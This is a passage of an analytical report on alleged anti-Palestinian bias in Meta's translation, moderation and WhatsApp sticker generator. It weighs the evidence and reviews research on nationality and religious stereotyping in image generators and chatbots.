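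It is more plausible that Meta did too little testing of how its systems treated Palestinians, in any language, than that the systems shared a weakness in Arabic. The cases have their subject in common, but most of the content in the Human Rights Watch cases was in English, and Instagram translated the Arabic in Khan Man's bio correctly. BSR's figures on wrongful removals do fit a weakness in Arabic.

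This would be neglect. The evidence for it is fairly strong in moderation, where Meta was audited in 2022, promised to improve, and then had a Hebrew filter that did not work when the war began. In translation, neglect is still an inference because Meta has not disclosed what tests it ran on bios, but a company that overlooked Palestinians in one system is somewhat more likely to have overlooked them in another. Neglect is also compatible with learned bias, because a model can learn an ugly association from its data that reaches the public only if nobody checks for it.

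Meta denied in October 2023 that it was deliberately suppressing anyone, but later evidence has made that denial harder to accept in full, at least for moderation. In an article carried by Portside, an anonymous source in Meta's Integrity Organization said internal reviews had found that Meta often removed pro-Palestinian posts that broke no rules. The source said that when staff raised this, leaders answered that they preferred enforcing too much to enforcing too little. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Drop Site News reported in April 2025, from leaked data, that Meta had complied with 94% of Israel's takedown requests since 7 October 2023.

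If these accounts are right, Meta knew about some of the harm and accepted it, which is worse than carelessness but different from setting out to silence Palestinians. Neither account concerns translation. The evidence on the mistranslations points away from intent, because Meta reportedly treated them as an urgent fault and traced them to a machine learning system.

### What happened to the demand for an explanation

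Senator Warren's December 2023 letter to Meta cited both faulty translations, but none of its numbered questions was about translation. Warren asked, for instance, how many Arabic posts from Palestine Meta had removed and how long users waited for an appeal, as The Intercept's *Sen. Elizabeth Warren Questions Meta Over Palestinian Censorship* (2023) reported. 7amleh was one of nine organisations that endorsed the letter, according to *Senator Warren Pushes Meta for Answers on Platform's Suppression of Palestine-related Content* (2023), a press release from Warren's office.

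Meta answered on 29 January 2024 with a six-page letter, much of it repeated from its public updates, according to The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024). Meta said that in the nine days after 7 October it had removed or put warnings on more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic. It did not break this figure down by language, so the figure cannot show whether Meta treated the two differently. Meta also confirmed that it had lowered the confidence level at which its systems act automatically, but did not mention the lower setting for the Palestinian territories. Warren told The Intercept that Meta insisted there had been no discrimination but refused to provide data to support this.

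Warren and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote again on 25 March 2024, repeating 19 questions, adding three, and setting a deadline of 8 April. They mentioned in passing that Meta had "mistranslated" Palestinian content, but again none of the 22 questions was about how this had happened. The closest was a repeated question about how many of the staff who review Arabic content were native speakers.

Human Rights Watch recommended that Meta disclose where and how it uses automated tools "to moderate or translate Palestine-related content", along with their error rates. Shtaya called for an independent audit of what Meta had changed since the BSR review. No audit of the translation system appears to have followed, and Meta has not published an account of the data behind it.

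In *New Research Reveals Systematic Suppression of Palestinian Digital Content Across Meta Platforms* (2026), its announcement of Cristiano's study, 7amleh again called for an independent human rights audit, this time of Meta's moderation of content about Palestine. The announcement does not mention translation.

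## Whether the WhatsApp sticker generator and other AI tools show the same bias

By early November 2023, WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, had begun to offer some users a generator that turns a typed prompt into stickers, small cartoon-like pictures for use in chats. On 2 November, two weeks after Meta apologised for the translation, the Guardian reported that the generator drew guns for prompts that mentioned Palestinians but no weapons. Prompts about Israelis, including one about the army, produced no guns. The coalition statement that cited the stickers came five days later.

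The table below combines three accounts of the tests: Arab News' *WhatsApp’s sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including ‘Palestine’* (2023), a Metro report that the British site SACPA reposted, and WebJosh's *WhatsApp's AI Shows Palestinian Children With Guns And Israelis With Books*, which gives the number of images for one prompt.

| Prompt | What the generator drew |
|---|---|
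| "Palestinian" | A gun or a boy with a gun; in one user's screenshots, a man with a gun |
| "Palestine" | A man with what looked like an AK-47 (Arab News) or a hand holding a gun (SACPA, WebJosh) |
| "Muslim boy Palestinian" | Four images of children, one of them a boy with an AK-47-style rifle |
| "Israeli boy" | Children playing football and reading |
| "Israel" | A dancer in blue and a man holding the Israeli flag |
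| "Israel army" | Soldiers smiling and praying, without guns, though swords flanked one of them |

Mezha.Media's *WhatsApp AI creates an image of a boy with a gun* (2023) reports that the pictures differed between users, but that all three Palestinian prompts produced a weapon of some kind. This variation probably explains why accounts of the results for "Palestine" disagree. WebJosh reports that several users got the same result, which can be true only in the sense that their pictures all showed a weapon.

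Meta employees had already reported and escalated the problem internally. Kevin McAlister, a Meta spokesperson, told the Guardian that the company was aware of it and working on it. He added that Meta had said at launch that its models, like all generative AI, "could return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs". That general warning is fair, but it does not explain why the guns appeared for one nationality and not the other.

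### Were the filters simply weak?

Meta's best defence is that the sticker generator drew weapons for almost anyone. The Independent reported that when the company launched it about a month earlier, users quickly shared armed cartoon characters, naked celebrities and child soldiers. Meta had blocked some words, but users got round the blocks with typos or other descriptions, according to nft now's *Meta’s AI-Generated Stickers Spark Controversy*. Meta already knew of the risk, according to The Decoder's *The Internet is already having "fun" with Meta's generative AI stickers*. Its paper on Emu, the image model behind the stickers, warned of biased and offensive pictures despite "multiple hours" of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output.

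Meta's filters were clearly poor, but a filter only decides whether a picture reaches the user. In most of the October examples, the user had asked for the offensive part, with prompts such as "Waluigi rifle" (Waluigi is a video game character) and "child soldier" in The Independent's report. When The Guardian typed "Palestinian", the model added a gun that the prompt had not mentioned.

nft now reports at least one exception, the prompt "World Trade Center", which led to problematic pictures on its own. This helps Meta's case a little, because Palestinians were not the only subject for which a neutral prompt went wrong. It also hints at the cause, since many of the best-known photographs of those buildings show the attack that destroyed them.

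The unarmed Israeli soldiers are the oddest result, because one would expect an army to have guns. An innocent explanation is that Meta's system suppressed weapons whenever a prompt contained a military word, perhaps after the embarrassment of the previous month. Such a rule would not have covered "Palestinian", which is not a military word. A prompt like "French army" could have tested this idea, but the reports do not mention one. The rule would also not explain the difference between the boys, because neither "Muslim boy Palestinian" nor "Israeli boy" is a military prompt, and only the Palestinian one produced a rifle.

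### How a nationality becomes linked with weapons

Developers train image generators on pictures paired with captions, mostly from the web. A typical generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, moving closer each time to a picture that fits the prompt. A one-word prompt such as "Palestinian" doesn't specify the person's age, clothes, surroundings or possessions, so the model fills in details that often accompanied the word in its training data.

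News photographs probably have a large influence here. A news agency's caption usually gives a gunman's nationality because it is part of the news, while a family posting a snapshot of a boy reading has no reason to write "Palestinian" under it. Guns can therefore appear far more often in pictures captioned "Palestinian" than in Palestinian life, even if every caption is accurate. For the stickers, this is an inference, since none of the reports examined Emu's training data.

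Research has also found stereotyping in other image generators. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) describes earlier work in which Stable Diffusion drew people with stereotypically Muslim or African-American features for words such as "terrorist" and "thug". This is the reverse of the sticker problem, since a model can draw terrorists as Muslims without drawing Muslims as terrorists. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) started from nationality instead. Across 135 nationalities, it found that stereotypical attributes were three times as likely as other attributes to appear in pictures of the people they are associated with. The most offensive pictures were of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia, so the problem extends well beyond the Middle East.

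Newer image models may be somewhat less biased. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the newer Flux-1 and found similar but weaker biases in Flux-1. For example, men made up 87% of the people Stable Diffusion drew doing something bad, and 68% of those Flux-1 drew. The comparison did not concern Palestinians.

One bad output was enough to prove the translation error because Khan Man's bio had a correct English translation. There is no equivalent correct picture of a Palestinian. Some Palestinians carry guns, as some Israelis do, so one armed figure among a thousand stickers would be very weak evidence of bias. Showing bias would require counting stickers and finding that guns appear more often for Palestinians than for other people.

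### What a fair test would need

The published counts are too small to reliably compare how often the generator drew guns for different nationalities. If it put a gun in a quarter of its pictures of boys, whatever their nationality, a set of four pictures of Israeli boys would still contain no gun about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The Guardian's case is stronger than this calculation suggests, because several prompts and several users produced the same contrast, but the reports do not give the number of attempts behind each result. A tester would need roughly fifty pictures per prompt to distinguish a rate of 25% from one of 5% with reasonable reliability.

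A test of the stickers would also need matched prompts, pairing "Muslim boy Palestinian" with "Jewish boy Israeli" and "Israel army" with equivalents for other countries. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) used this design with the image generator DALL-E 3. Its prompts described people jogging, cooking or drinking coffee, and only the country changed. The system raised safety flags whenever the country was South Sudan, so the researchers had to drop that country. Filters can evidently treat nationalities unequally too, so a sticker test should count refused prompts as well as images that show guns.

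Including Ukrainians or Syrians would help, because their countries also appear in the news mainly because of war. If "Ukrainian" produced as many guns as "Palestinian", the association would be with war reporting in general. The people who count the weapons should not know which prompt produced each picture. Flags and clothing would sometimes reveal the prompt, but a rater's sympathies are less likely to affect the answer to "is there a gun?" than to "is this offensive?"

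A tester also has to know how much the output varies for reasons unrelated to bias. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) measured this for language models. It compared answers to questions that differed only in which country was the aggressor, and scored the inconsistency from 0 to 15. On a sample of questions about hostile countries, swapping the countries gave an average score of 3.78. Merely rewording the first line of the question gave 2.54, so about two thirds of the apparent bias was ordinary variation.

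### Studies of chatbots

Research on chatbots is more extensive, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers asked. King, Abbas and Jegić (2026), in *The political economy of AI*, compared ChatGPT's answers about Palestine in English and Arabic. They found anti-Palestinian bias in both languages, in loaded wording and in what the answers left out, such as Palestinians' status as refugees and their right of return. Whether an omission counts as bias depends on what a reader thinks a short answer should contain. The study also did not compare answers about Palestinians with answers about other peoples, so it cannot show that ChatGPT treats Palestinians worse than others.

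Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes, repeating each question 50 times in Hebrew and 50 times in Arabic. The estimates were on average 34% lower in Hebrew, with a margin of 11 points. When they asked more generally what had happened, the word "terrorist" appeared over six times as often in the Hebrew answers, while the Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often. A check with GPT-4 on ten of the strikes showed the same trend in death tolls.

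The gap was almost the same, at 33%, for Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets, with lower figures in Turkish than in Kurdish, so a specific prejudice against Palestinians is an unlikely explanation. The model's answers seem to reflect the views of people who write in each language, and they also mix up different strikes. The death tolls it gave in Arabic were well above those in the Arabic news reports the researchers checked.

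The evidence that language models link people with terrorism is strongest for Arabs and Muslims as broad groups. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021), the source of the "Two Muslims walked into a" experiment, also found that GPT-3 linked Muslims with violence when it completed analogies and wrote stories. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) tested four later models, including Meta's LLaMA-3. The prompts asked for a debate between a "modern" and a "stereotyped" expert, and the model had to choose a group for each role from a shuffled list of five. A model with no preference would pick each group 20% of the time.

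In the English debates about terrorism, the models gave Arabs the stereotyped role in 89.3% (GPT-4o), 96.7% (LLaMA-3), 99.2% (DeepSeek) and 99.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of cases. All four did so slightly less often in Arabic. However, the prompt required a stereotyped group, so a model that ranked Arabs only a little ahead of the others could still choose them most of the time. Saeed and colleagues reply that the models also wrote stereotyped arguments for the characters, which goes beyond naming a group. The list of groups did not include Palestinians or Israelis.

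The bias looks much milder in other tasks. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models that rated people's traits. Eighteen rated people with Arab names as less angry than others, the opposite of the stereotype, although the average difference was tiny and statistically significant in only three models. All 19 still showed bias by rating them as less compliant. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found that the "Israeli" stories GPT-4o-mini wrote contained no terrorists. The villains were masked vandals or property developers, and Palestinians appeared as friends.

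Abboud and colleagues provide the best direct comparison between Israelis and Palestinians. They gave seven models 5,600 pairs of questions about invented war crimes and other violations of international law, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the answers. Israel and Palestine were among the most unevenly treated pairs, with an average score of 4.85, but neither was consistently favoured. Of 259 comparisons, 102 favoured Israel, 75 favoured Palestine and 82 favoured neither, and the lean towards Israel reversed when the researchers asked the judge in a different way. The method can detect a clear preference, as it did when Israel fared better than Iran by 171 to 22.

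Some researchers have found bias against Israelis. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked four models 8,600 times each how far they agreed with statements about Jews and Israel. ADL's *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025) reports bias in all four, most of all in Meta's Llama. Meta and Google objected to the use of older or developer versions and of multiple-choice questions, according to Jewish Insider's *Leading AI tools demonstrate ‘concerning’ bias against Israel and Jews* (2025). The ADL also describes no matching statements about Palestinians, so agreement with a harsh statement about Israel might reflect a readiness to agree with harsh statements about any country at war.

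### How this bears on the translation error

The chatbot studies make it more plausible that a Meta model could link Arabs with terrorism, since LLaMA-3 did so in nearly every English debate. They also suggest that the link depends on the task, since it was strong when a model had to name a group for a hostile role and weak or absent when it rated a particular person. Khan Man's bio gave the translation model very little context, as a one-word prompt does for the sticker generator, but the comparison is loose because these tasks differ in many other ways.

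None of the studies tested translation, and most of those on terrorism or violence dealt with Arabs or Muslims in general, so they cannot show whether "Afghan" would have produced the same word in the bio. Chatbot developers also train their models to avoid offensive answers, and a translation model may have had no such training. The stickers are closer in date to the error and come from the same company. But Emu learned from pictures and captions, and there is no public evidence that it shared data with the translation system.

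GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude made much the same choice as Meta's LLaMA-3, which complicates 7amleh's focus on Meta because it suggests that the association comes from text the whole industry uses. Meta was still responsible for checking its sticker generator before release, and typing "Palestinian" into it a few times would probably have produced a sticker with a gun.
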